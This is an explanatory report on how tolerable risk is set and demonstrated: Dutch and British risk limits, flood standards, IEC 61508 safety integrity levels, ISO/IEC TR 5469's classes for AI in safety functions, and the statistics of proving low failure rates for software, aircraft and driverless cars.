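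A single line also leaves out what society gains from the activity. DEGAS, the Dutch government's advisers on aviation safety, objected in *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011) that the Dutch measure of societal risk had become a count of simultaneous deaths, with no place for benefits. When the authorities tried the industrial line on Schiphol airport, the airport greatly exceeded it, and they allowed this because compliance would have cost too much. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix conclude in *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source* (2022) that the line did not suit airports, and that exceeding it did not show Schiphol to be unacceptable. That is reasonable, but if an activity can be exempted from a limit because it is valuable, its value is part of the criterion, and it would be better to say so in advance.

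### How often may a dike fail?

For floods, a Dutch technical advisory committee and engineers at Delft developed a more general method. They started from accident statistics, on the assumption that the risks people live with reveal what society accepts. To allow for people's greater tolerance of dangers that they choose and benefit from, the method uses a policy factor, β (beta):

tolerable individual risk = β × 1 in 10,000 per year

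The baseline of 1 in 10,000 is roughly a young man's yearly risk of dying in traffic. TU Delft lists these values:

| Activity | Policy factor | Tolerable risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living behind a dike | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory or LPG station | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |

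Floods get a higher factor than factories because people who live behind a dike benefit from living in a prosperous delta. The method assumes that a factory's neighbours gain nothing from it, even though some of them work there.

People may also put up with a risk because they have no choice. Jongejan gives the example of a poor man who drives an old, unsafe car to work and so accepts a high risk, though hardly voluntarily. Jongejan would rather base the factor on what it would cost to avoid the risk and what people would lose by doing so. The factor would then be easier to defend, but its values would be much harder to list in a table.

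For societal risk, the committee set a limit for the whole country:

average deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation ≤ β × 100

The standard deviation measures how widely the yearly death toll varies around its average. Suppose one system has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100. Both cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second. The left side of the formula comes to about 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second, so the second system uses nearly ten times as much of the national allowance.

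A designer needs a limit for one site. Suppose an accident at a site kills N people with a probability of C ÷ N². The standard deviation of the site's yearly death toll is then close to N × √(C ÷ N²), or √C, whatever the value of N. This is why a limit on the standard deviation leads to a slope of 2. If the country has a number of identical, independent sites, their combined standard deviation is √(number of sites) × √C. Leaving out the average, which is usually much smaller, gives:

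C = (β × 100 ÷ (3 × √number of sites))²

No single value of the policy factor β produces both Dutch industrial rules. With 1,000 chemical sites, a β of 0.03 gives a C of 0.001, which reproduces the industrial line. But the one-in-a-million limit for individuals requires a β of 0.01, which would make the line nine times stricter.

### The dike example, recalculated

Each of the three criteria gives an acceptable failure probability, and the strictest one is used. TU Delft applies this method to the roughly 100 Dutch dike rings, areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. For individual risk, the conversion formula gives 1 in 10,000 per year, the same as the result already worked out for a polder.

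For societal risk, β is 0.1 and the number of sites is 100, so:

C = (0.1 × 100 ÷ (3 × 10))² = (1/3)² ≈ 0.11

A flood that kills N people may therefore happen with a probability of at most 0.11 ÷ N² per year. This equals 1 in 10,000 when N is about 33. Above that number of deaths, the societal limit is stricter than the individual one. The example assumes that a flood kills one in ten of those exposed, so the societal limit is stricter in any area with more than about 330 people.

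The economic criterion looks for the cheapest combination of dike-building and flood damage. TU Delft assumes, for illustration, €50 million of damage for every death and a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose also that raising the dike costs €5 million per metre, and that every extra 0.33 metres makes a flood about 2.7 times less likely. Total costs are lowest when the yearly flood probability is:

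€5 million × 0.33 × 0.025 ÷ damage = 0.000825 ÷ N

| Deaths if the area floods | Individual limit | Societal limit | Economic optimum | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 225 | 1 in 6,100 | Individual |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22,500 | 1 in 61,000 | Economic |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1.2 million | Societal |

With these costs, the individual limit is the strictest criterion up to about 8 deaths, the economic optimum is the strictest from there to about 135, and the societal limit is the strictest above that. The point at 33 deaths, where the individual and societal limits cross, matters only if the economic criterion is left out or dikes are much more expensive.

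The flood risk in real dike rings far exceeded this societal limit. Jonkman and colleagues made preliminary estimates for the whole country, assuming that every defence met the standards of the time. For South Holland they put the probability of a flood at 1 in 10,000 per year and the average death toll at 1,566. Its FN curve touched a line with a C of 103, more than 900 times the 0.11 in the example. Making the defences safe enough to meet the limit would have been extremely expensive.

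The formula also assumes that the sites fail independently, but one storm can flood several dike rings. In 1953 the sea broke through in about 140 places, across roughly 10 of today's dike rings. If all 100 rings always flooded together, their standard deviations would add up, and C would have to be 100 times smaller to keep the country within the same limit.

### The flood standards since 2017

The older Dutch standards specified how extreme a water level each dike had to withstand. They were based largely on cost-benefit analyses from the 1950s and 1960s, which did not consider loss of life separately. A dike can fail before the water reaches the top, so the probability of a flood differs from the frequency of a given water level.

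Since 2017 the standards have limited the probability that a flood defence itself fails. The amended Water Act gave each stretch of the main defences a warning level, at which the authorities must begin to prepare improvements, and a less strict minimum that the stretch must meet. The warning levels mostly range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 per year, depending on what lies behind the dike. The level for the stretch that protects the Borssele nuclear power station is 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

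The government aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody behind these defences has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. In 2008 an official committee had proposed a limit of 1 in a million, which Jonkman and colleagues doubted was feasible. The chosen limit is ten times more lenient than both the committee's proposal and the limit for homes near a chemical plant. The government set a stricter standard where cost-benefit analysis or the danger of a very large death toll justified more protection.

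Flood standards bind the state, which makes them harder to enforce than rules for a factory. Jonkman and colleagues wrote that, under the law as of 2010, nobody could successfully sue the central government if its budget kept it from meeting a flood standard, since parliament approves both the budget and the standard. The standards still mattered, because they made it almost impossible to overlook a weak dike.

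### Are FN lines coherent?

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A made-up comparison shows the difficulty. Plant A has a fatal accident once in 100,000 years. One in a hundred of these accidents kills 100 people, and the rest kill 10. Plant B has a fatal accident once in 67,000 years, and every one kills exactly 10 people. Plant A passes because it is exactly on the Dutch line, while Plant B fails because it is above the line at 10 deaths.

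Suppose a regulator measures the harm of an accident by the square of the number of deaths, which roughly matches the aversion to disasters that the slope of 2 suggests. Plant A's expected harm is about 0.0020 per year and plant B's is 0.0015. The regulator should prefer plant B, but the line rules out B and permits A. This happens because an FN line checks each size of accident separately. It makes no allowance for a plant that can't have a huge accident, even though such a plant could have more small ones without increasing its total expected harm. Jongejan shows that somebody whose judgments always matched the line would have to think every fatal accident equally bad, however many people it killed.

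The result also depends on how activities are divided. A site where an accident that kills 100 people is expected once in 6 million years exceeds the limit. If the owner splits the site into two companies with half the risk each, both comply, although the neighbours are no safer. Jongejan found the same problem in a similar limit that applied to each kilometre of a route for dangerous goods. A 25-kilometre route that is exactly at the limit everywhere passes, while a route of the same length with one kilometre at five times the limit and almost no risk elsewhere fails, even though its total risk is about a fifth of the first route's.

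Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule to minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst scores how bad each size of accident would be, multiplies each score by the probability of that accident and adds up the results. This avoids the contradictions because all accidents count towards one total. But somebody still has to choose the scores, and the rule only ranks the options, without setting a threshold for when the best one is safe enough.

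Jonkman and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to derive FN lines from the theory of rational choice, but say the lines have proved useful in practice. This is a fair defence of a line used as a reference value, since an authority can depart from it when the result is absurd and explain why. The defence is much weaker where the line is binding, as in Flanders, the neighbouring region of Belgium, where no part of a site's FN curve may cross it. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix, who work for the Flemish government, compare such a limit to a bucket that slowly fills as people move in around a plant. Earlier developments are free to use up the space, and the one that would make the bucket overflow is refused, even if it adds little risk and brings great benefits.

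Judging each new development on its own has the opposite fault, because nobody notices the total risk. In Toulouse, a chemical plant moved away from the growing city four times between 1675 and the First World War. It then stayed put while the city spread towards it, and it exploded in 2001.

### The calculation behind the limit

A binding limit of one in a million requires a calculation that everyone can reproduce. When the authorities compared different consultants' calculations for the same plant, the results differed widely. So in 2006 they chose a single software package, with a manual that fixes most of the inputs.

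van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, criticised this method on behalf of the Hazardous Substances Council, a body that advised the government. They examined the case of a road tanker that bursts at an LPG filling station and produces a fireball. The prescribed method put the one-in-a-million contour 50 metres from the filling point. Raising the probability of the explosion by half moved the contour to 100 metres, and raising it tenfold moved it to 190 metres.

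The critics traced the official probability back to three studies from between 1969 and 1975, mainly of steam vessels. Dutch analysts had then lowered the figure at least tenfold without a thorough explanation. HSE's figure for fixed installations was 40 to 140 times higher. The Dutch method also left out human error and gave operators little or no credit for extra safety measures. They concluded that the results were stable only because the authorities had fixed the inputs.

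Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), who worked at the public institute that manages the software, replied in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*. They found that calculations had become much more uniform, that local authorities could check them and that there were fewer disputes. A company could propose a different model if it proved that the model was better and let competitors use it, though only two companies' requests had been received in five years. They admitted that users tended to forget the uncertainty in the results, and that moving a contour by a few metres could make a building plan illegal. New science was also hard to introduce, because any update could change what people were allowed to build on their land.

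Neighbours and companies should be able to expect the same answer from any competent analyst, but a shared method can give everybody the same wrong answer. In practice, the people who choose the failure rates also set the limit. If the true probability of an explosion is ten times the official one, homes on the contour face a risk of about 1 in 100,000 instead of the legal limit of 1 in a million.

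### Risk-averse for factories, risk-neutral for floods

Jongejan noticed that the Dutch state valued lives differently in its two best-known safety policies. The industrial line gave extra weight to large death tolls, whereas the cost-benefit analyses for dikes counted every death equally, even though floods were far more likely than industrial accidents to kill thousands of people at once. If one death counts as €1 million, 100 deaths would count as €100 million in the flood analyses. On a quadratic scale, which matches the slope of the industrial line, they would count as €10 billion.

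Unequal levels of risk can be reasonable. If preventing a death from flooding costs much more than preventing one from an explosion, it makes sense to accept more flood risk. For the same reason, Jongejan objected to using one FN line for every industrial site. He argued that fairness requires equal limits on individual risk, but that a limit on societal risk is a way of balancing costs and benefits, which vary from site to site.

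That argument can justify different failure probabilities, but not weighting 100 deaths differently depending on whether water or gas caused them. The later flood standards reduced the inconsistency by taking large death tolls into account. Jongejan suggested showing decision-makers the FN curve for each level of flood protection next to its financial costs and benefits, and letting them decide how much extra weight to give a disaster.

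## Turning a tolerable risk into a target for one system: IEC 61508

The British and Dutch limits apply to the risk to people, but an engineer who orders a shutdown system for a chemical plant needs a limit on the system's failure probability. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives a method for setting that limit. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as opening a water valve when a vessel gets too hot. Some industries have their own standards based on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

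### Who supplies the tolerable risk

IEC 61508 does not set a tolerable risk. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of Part 5, leaves the tolerable frequency of an accident to national law and to "the criteria specified by the user organisation". IEC does not specify how reliable any particular safety function must be or prescribe a way of deciding. It lists sources a company can use, including the regulator's guidelines, industry standards, independent experts and discussions with the parties involved.

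*Legacy Systems* (2009), a guide to older safety equipment from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, is blunter. It tells companies that they must decide their own tolerable risk and that management, usually the board, is responsible for this decision. It then refers them to the figures in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

IEC has good reason to leave the choice open, because the same pressure switch may protect an empty field or a school, and a committee of engineers from many countries cannot know which. But this gives a company a lot of discretion. IEC even lets the company decide how steep its FN line should be, depending on its aversion to large accidents, whereas in the Netherlands the state decided this. IEC also counts the views of people exposed to a hazard among the important factors, but a company could complete every step of the calculation without asking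 them.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Suppose a reaction at a chemical plant overheats about once every ten years. An AI-based shutdown system monitors the sensors and should stop the reaction each time. If the system fails, the vessel bursts and a toxic cloud kills ten neighbours. The person who lives nearest has a 1 in 10 chance of dying in such an accident.

An analyst starts by describing the hazard, here the burst vessel and its consequences, and estimates how often it would happen without the shutdown system. The answer is once in ten years. The analyst then takes a tolerable frequency from the law, the regulator or the company. Say the board will tolerate one such accident in 10,000 years. The shutdown system must make accidents 1,000 times rarer, which IEC calls the necessary risk reduction. This leads directly to the acceptable probability of failure on demand, the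 chance that a protective system does not work when the plant needs it:

acceptable probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident frequency ÷ frequency of demands

In this example, it is 1 in 10,000 per year divided by 1 in 10 per year, or 1 in 1,000. The last step is to find the safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands that limit how often a safety function may fail.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
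|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The second column is for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and the third is for those that act more often or continuously. The last column converts the hourly figures into years of operation. If an AI system controlled the reactor continuously, and any dangerous failure burst the vessel, there would be no separate demands to count, so the board's limit of one accident in 10,000 years would apply directly to its dangerous failures. Dividing that limit by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1 in 88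 million per hour, which is in SIL 3.

Each band includes its stricter limit but not its looser one, so a target of exactly 1 in 1,000 counts as SIL 2. But an engineer who orders only "a SIL 2 system" may receive one that fails on almost 1 demand in 100. That would cause an accident about once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the board allowed. The order should therefore state the target failure probability as well as the band.

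For a single system, IEC accepts no target failure probability below 1 in 100,000 per demand, or 1 in a billion per hour, because it considers this the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve. A plant that needs a lower probability must add an independent safeguard or change the process.

### The plant under British and Dutch limits

The board's figure of one accident in 10,000 years was invented. Replacing it with the public limits in "Setting limits on the risk to one person" and "Setting limits on accidents that kill many people" gives two very different targets.

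| | HSE's outer limit | Dutch limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to the nearest resident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accident frequency this allows | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Limit for accidents killing ten or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Necessary risk reduction | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Acceptable probability of failure on demand | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
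| SIL | Strict end of SIL 1 | Strict end of SIL 3 |

The second row is the first divided by the resident's 1 in 10 chance of dying in an accident. In both countries, the limit for one person and the limit for large accidents happen to give the same target because the example assumes ten deaths. Municipalities no longer have to apply the FN line, the Dutch limit for large accidents, but the limit for one person is binding and gives the same target.

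With 100 deaths instead of ten, HSE's FN line would require a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand, and the old Dutch line would require 1 in a million. The Dutch figure is beyond the SIL scale, so no single shutdown system could meet it, with or without AI.

At HSE's 1 in 100, the operator must still apply the ALARP test. Suppose the plant will run for another 25 years and the operator uses HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per prevented fatality. A system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 would avoid:

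(1/1,000 − 1/10,000) × 10 × 25 = 0.225 expected deaths

That is worth £225,000. The nearest resident is at HSE's limit, so a disproportion factor of ten is appropriate, and the operator would have to spend up to £2.25 million on the better system. The next tenfold improvement, to 1 in 10,000, avoids only a tenth as many deaths and is worth £22,500, so even with a factor of ten the operator could refuse to pay more than £225,000 for it. If each improvement costs £500,000, the British plant ends up at 1 in 1,000, which is ten times more lenient than the Dutch result rather than a hundred times. Using a current value for a prevented fatality would raise these spending limits, but it would change the outcome only if it were more than double the old value.

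At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, the nearest resident's risk would be one in a million per year, where HSE's broadly acceptable region begins. The 61508 Association also describes a lower line for large accidents, a hundred times below HSE's upper one, and for ten deaths it also gives 1 in 10,000. For this plant, the highest risk that Dutch law permits is therefore the level at which a British regulator would usually stop asking for further reductions. Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, whether Britain requires a lower failure probability depends on the cost of achieving it.

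Both targets apply only if the vessel is the only hazard on the site. If there are others, IEC suggests giving each safety function a percentage of the limit on a resident's risk, based on experience with similar facilities. With five equal hazards, the targets would tighten to 1 in 500 under HSE's limit and 1 in 50,000 under the Dutch one, so the Dutch plant would need SIL 4.

### Risk graphs and layers of protection

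A large plant may have hundreds of safety functions, and companies often use quicker methods than a full calculation for each. Part 5 illustrates several of these methods.

A risk graph is a decision tree. A team answers a few questions about an accident, such as how many people it could kill, how often anyone is nearby, whether they could escape, and how often the accident would happen without protection. The team picks a range for each answer, and the resulting branch ends in a SIL. The team needs no failure statistics and may never see a tolerable frequency.

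The graph still depends on a tolerable frequency, because somebody had to calibrate the graph by choosing the ranges and the SIL at the end of each branch. Suppose the example plant's branch covers accidents that would kill between one and ten people and would happen between once a year and once in ten years. To be certain that every plant on the branch meets HSE's limit, the company has to assume the worst combination, ten deaths and a demand every year. That requires a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, although the example plant needs only 1 in 100. IEC calls this calibration very conservative, because few plants are at the worst end of every range. If the company calibrates for a typical plant instead, it will save money, but some of its plants will exceed the limit.

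Replacing HSE's limit with the Dutch one would raise the required SIL on this branch by two levels without changing the graph's questions. Someone who ticks "up to ten deaths" and "less than once a year" therefore cannot tell from the graph which country's or board's judgement determined the result.

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the event that sets off an accident by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the plant's cooling breaks down once a year. An alarm sounds, and the operators fail to correct the problem one time in ten, so the next layer, the shutdown system, has to act once in ten years. The analyst compares the accident frequency that remains after all the layers with what IEC calls the tolerable mitigated event likelihood. If the remaining frequency is too high, the size of the gap determines the SIL of the shutdown system.

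This method makes the value judgement easier to find because the tolerable likelihood must be stated as a number. Companies usually take it from an internal table that lists one frequency for each severity of accident, so an analyst can apply it without asking who chose it. Deciding how much risk reduction to credit to each layer is also a judgement. If the operators actually fail half the time, the shutdown system has to act every two years and accidents are five times as frequent as the analysis predicts.

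Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the layers fail independently. IEC warns about common cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards, such as a broken sensor that feeds both the alarm and the shutdown system. With AI, a trained model shared by several layers can be another common cause. Two layers that each fail on 1 demand in 100 fail together on 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but on 1 in 100 if both rely on the same model and miss the same unusual reactions.

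The full calculation is the easiest of the three methods to challenge, because the tolerable frequency appears explicitly in a short piece of arithmetic. This is a strong argument for using it when the safety function is new and the people at risk do not work for the company.

### What the number covers

The probabilities in the SIL table come from engineering experience with parts that wear out or break. A relay sticks or a valve corrodes at an unpredictable moment, but over thousands of relays and valves the failure rate is fairly steady. Engineers can therefore calculate how often a system built from such parts will fail. If a fault stays hidden until the next test, the usual approximation for a single component is:

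average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A component that fails dangerously once in 5,000 years on average meets the Dutch target of 1 in 10,000 if it gets a full test every year. With a full test only every five years, it reaches 1 in 2,000. The probability rises from close to zero just after a test to about twice the average just before the next, so IEC suggests that a company may want to limit the maximum as well as the average.

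Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is a systematic failure, which means it has a definite cause and only a change to the design or way of working can remove it. The program gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. A yearly test of the valve will not find the mistake, and a second computer running the same program will repeat it.

IEC holds that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, so its standard controls software by prescribing how developers work. The current edition of Part 3, IEC (2010), requires more demanding methods for software that needs a higher level of "systematic capability". Developers must specify what the software should do, design it in a disciplined way, check each stage against the one before and keep records of each step.

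By convention, developers who meet all the requirements of IEC 61508 can claim that the safety function has achieved its target failure probability, even though nobody has measured how often the software fails. A claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for a shutdown system therefore combines a calculation about its hardware with a judgement about how the developers wrote its software.

The IEC bases the prescribed methods on industry experience and judgement. That is reasonable for conventional software, which engineers have used in safety systems for decades, but experience and judgement don't show that the SIL 3 methods produce a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rather than, say, 1 in 300. Industry doesn't yet have most of the comparable experience with trained models.

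### Why trained models do not fit

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), explains the difficulty. Developers of conventional software start from a specification and write code to meet it. In machine learning, the data largely define what the system does. If the training data leave out an important case, the model may be wrong in that case, and adding more examples of common cases can make it worse at rare ones. The parameters of a neural network are also often too complex for anyone to understand or verify. A reviewer checking the model against its specification may therefore lack both a complete specification and a readable model.

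A trained model's errors are systematic, even if they look random. Suppose the shutdown system's hardware meets the target of 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 50 overheating events begins in a way absent from the training data, and the model misses all of these. The system then fails on about 1 demand in 50, which is 200 times the target, and the vessel bursts about once in 500 years. Better hardware would not prevent these failures. The failure probability depends on the plant as well as the model, because a change of raw material could make these unfamiliar events more common.

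A developer could try to measure the failure rate directly, but this becomes very hard at low rates, as "Showing that an AI system meets its target" explains.

TR 5469 sorts AI by how far existing safety standards can cope with it. The edition that India adopted unchanged, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI under existing safety standards. An example is a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand.
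- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

One system can contain components from several classes. The software libraries underneath a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

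The report also sorts AI by what it does. The last column applies its levels to the example plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system | Decides when to stop the reaction |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making such decisions | Checks the sensors for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system but does not run in it | Suggests code or test cases |
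| C | Can affect the safety function indirectly | Controls the reactor's normal temperature |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | Schedules deliveries |

At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class of AI. At every other level, the report offers no acceptable way to use Class III AI and allows Classes I and II only if the model stops learning before it enters service. If a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually departs from what its developers tested.

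Steimers and Bömer, two researchers at a German institute for occupational safety, criticised a draft of this scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, the German commission on safety standards. They objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, and that the classes depend only on whether safety standards apply, not on the features of the technology. Both objections hold for the published version. The scheme puts a neural network in Class I if existing standards can cope with it, so it doesn't help an engineer work out whether they can. The scheme is still useful as a warning, since it requires a developer who claims Class II to name the additional methods.

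Like IEC 61508, TR 5469 relies on a tolerable risk set elsewhere. It asks developers to show that their acceptance criteria agree with a general principle such as ALARP or the French rule GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

The most cautious reading of the scheme would move the example plant's AI from level A1 to level C. The AI would run the reactor, and a conventional system would shut the reactor down in an emergency. The AI could then affect safety only by changing the number of demands on the shutdown system. If it let the reaction overheat every year instead of every ten years, the shutdown system would need a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 under HSE's outer limit and 1 in 100,000 under the Dutch limits, which is the lowest failure probability the SIL scale covers. If the AI made overheating rarer, the target would be less strict, but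 the operator would need evidence of the lower rate before relying on it.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The latest published edition of IEC 61508 is from 2010. Voting on Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists them as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

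When Steimers and Bömer wrote their article, the revision was not expected to deal with AI. IEC has since added definitions of three AI-related "software technology classes", and the February 2025 draft of Part 1 refers to TR 5469 for details of them. The draft applies the standard to class I software, applies it to class II only in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes class III. Engineers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs a class III model. This could easily mislead a buyer, because a "SIL 3" label on the computer does not cover the model's decisions.

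The rules for most trained models will therefore depend on TS 22440. Unlike TR 5469, which only provides information, this series is to contain requirements, set out in Part 1. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 on its *Artificial intelligence* page as a project begun in February 2025. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 2 offers guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 contains examples, and the voting and comment period on its draft ended on 10 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* project listing.

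An operator who wants to install the AI-based shutdown system today can calculate its target in a few minutes, but the published edition of IEC 61508 contains no accepted way to claim that a trained model meets that target.

### The three methods compared

The table sets IEC 61508 beside the two methods that can supply it with a tolerable risk.

| | HSE | IEC 61508 | Dutch rules |
|---|---|---|---|
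| Who chooses | HSE writes guidelines, the operator proposes a figure for each system and the courts settle disputes | National law, the regulator or the company's board | The national government sets limits; local authorities judge the risk of large accidents |
| Unit | Deaths per person per year; accidents per year that kill many | Failures per demand or per hour | Deaths per person per year; accidents per year that kill many; floods per year |
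| Number | 1 in 10,000 for the public, 1 in 1,000 for workers; 1 in 5,000 for accidents killing 50 or more | No tolerable risk; SILs run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 per demand | 1 in 1 million near industry, 1 in 100,000 behind dikes; formerly 0.001 ÷ N² for large industrial accidents |
| Role of benefits | Normally none above the limit; below it, the operator weighs safety against cost | None in the calculation; they matter only when somebody chooses the tolerable risk | None in the limit for individuals near industry; authorities weigh them for large accidents and flood defences |
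| Below the limit | The operator must reduce the risk further until the cost is grossly disproportionate | The system has met its target, and any further duty comes from the law or the company | The limit for individuals requires nothing more; under the old rules, authorities also had to justify increases in the risk of large accidents |
| Target for the example plant | 1 in 100 per demand at most, then lower under ALARP | Whatever follows from the tolerable risk supplied | 1 in 10,000 per demand |

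## Showing that an AI system meets its target

Under the Dutch limits, the AI-based shutdown system at the example plant may fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Its developer could simulate overheating reactions and count how often the system misses one. The number of simulations needed is simple to calculate, but for stricter targets it soon exceeds what a developer could run.

### The rule of three

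Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run doesn't prove that p is zero, because a system that fails rarely may have been lucky. By the convention of 95 per cent confidence, the tester rules out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies:

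(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, and about 300 to support the 1 in 100 that HSE's outer limit requires. If the system fails once during the tests, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the developer needs about 47,000 simulated emergencies instead of 30,000.

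The 95 per cent means that if developers applied the test to many systems that were too dangerous, at most one in twenty would pass by luck. It doesn't mean that a passing system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how safe such systems usually are.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. To support a limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the strict end of SIL 3, they need 300 million hours without such a failure, or about 34,000 years. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour requires ten times as long. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would shorten the 34,000 years to 34, provided the copies face different and realistic conditions.

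### How aviation manages without the test

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from an accident rate. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators made the convenient assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is one in a billion per hour. Like HSE's Canvey Island limit, the figure is based on a danger that people had already tolerated.

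A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 200 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, so no airline could run a test that long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which programmers find faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

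Having separate teams write two programs for the same job could shorten testing, but the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. If each program fails in 1 hour out of 32,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each program to the 1-in-32,000 level would take only 11 years. However, two teams can misread the same specification or mishandle the same difficult case. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

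According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, similarly doubted that anyone could validate software to such levels. A simple model shows why past success is limited evidence. If an observer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is t ÷ (t + s). Under this model, a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without one. For a 99.9 per cent chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without failure, it would need 999,000 failure-free hours already. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

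In aviation, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware and add backups until the total is low enough, but they rely on procedure for software. The industry's software standard is DO-178C. Like IEC 61508, it requires stricter methods for programs whose failure would be more dangerous, but it doesn't translate the use of those methods into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Investigators also study accidents and near misses, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft. The good safety record of airliners suggests that these practices work, though it cannot show that a particular new program meets the limit.

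### Counting crashes

Driverless cars are a much easier case. Crashes are common and visible, American operators must report them, and crash rates can naturally be measured per mile driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet must cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does no worse. They estimated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, as quoted in Smith (2018), *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers. When the report appeared, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

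Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles to show that it is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance alone could easily move the fleet's total up or down by six or seven, so the difference is only just large enough to be convincing.

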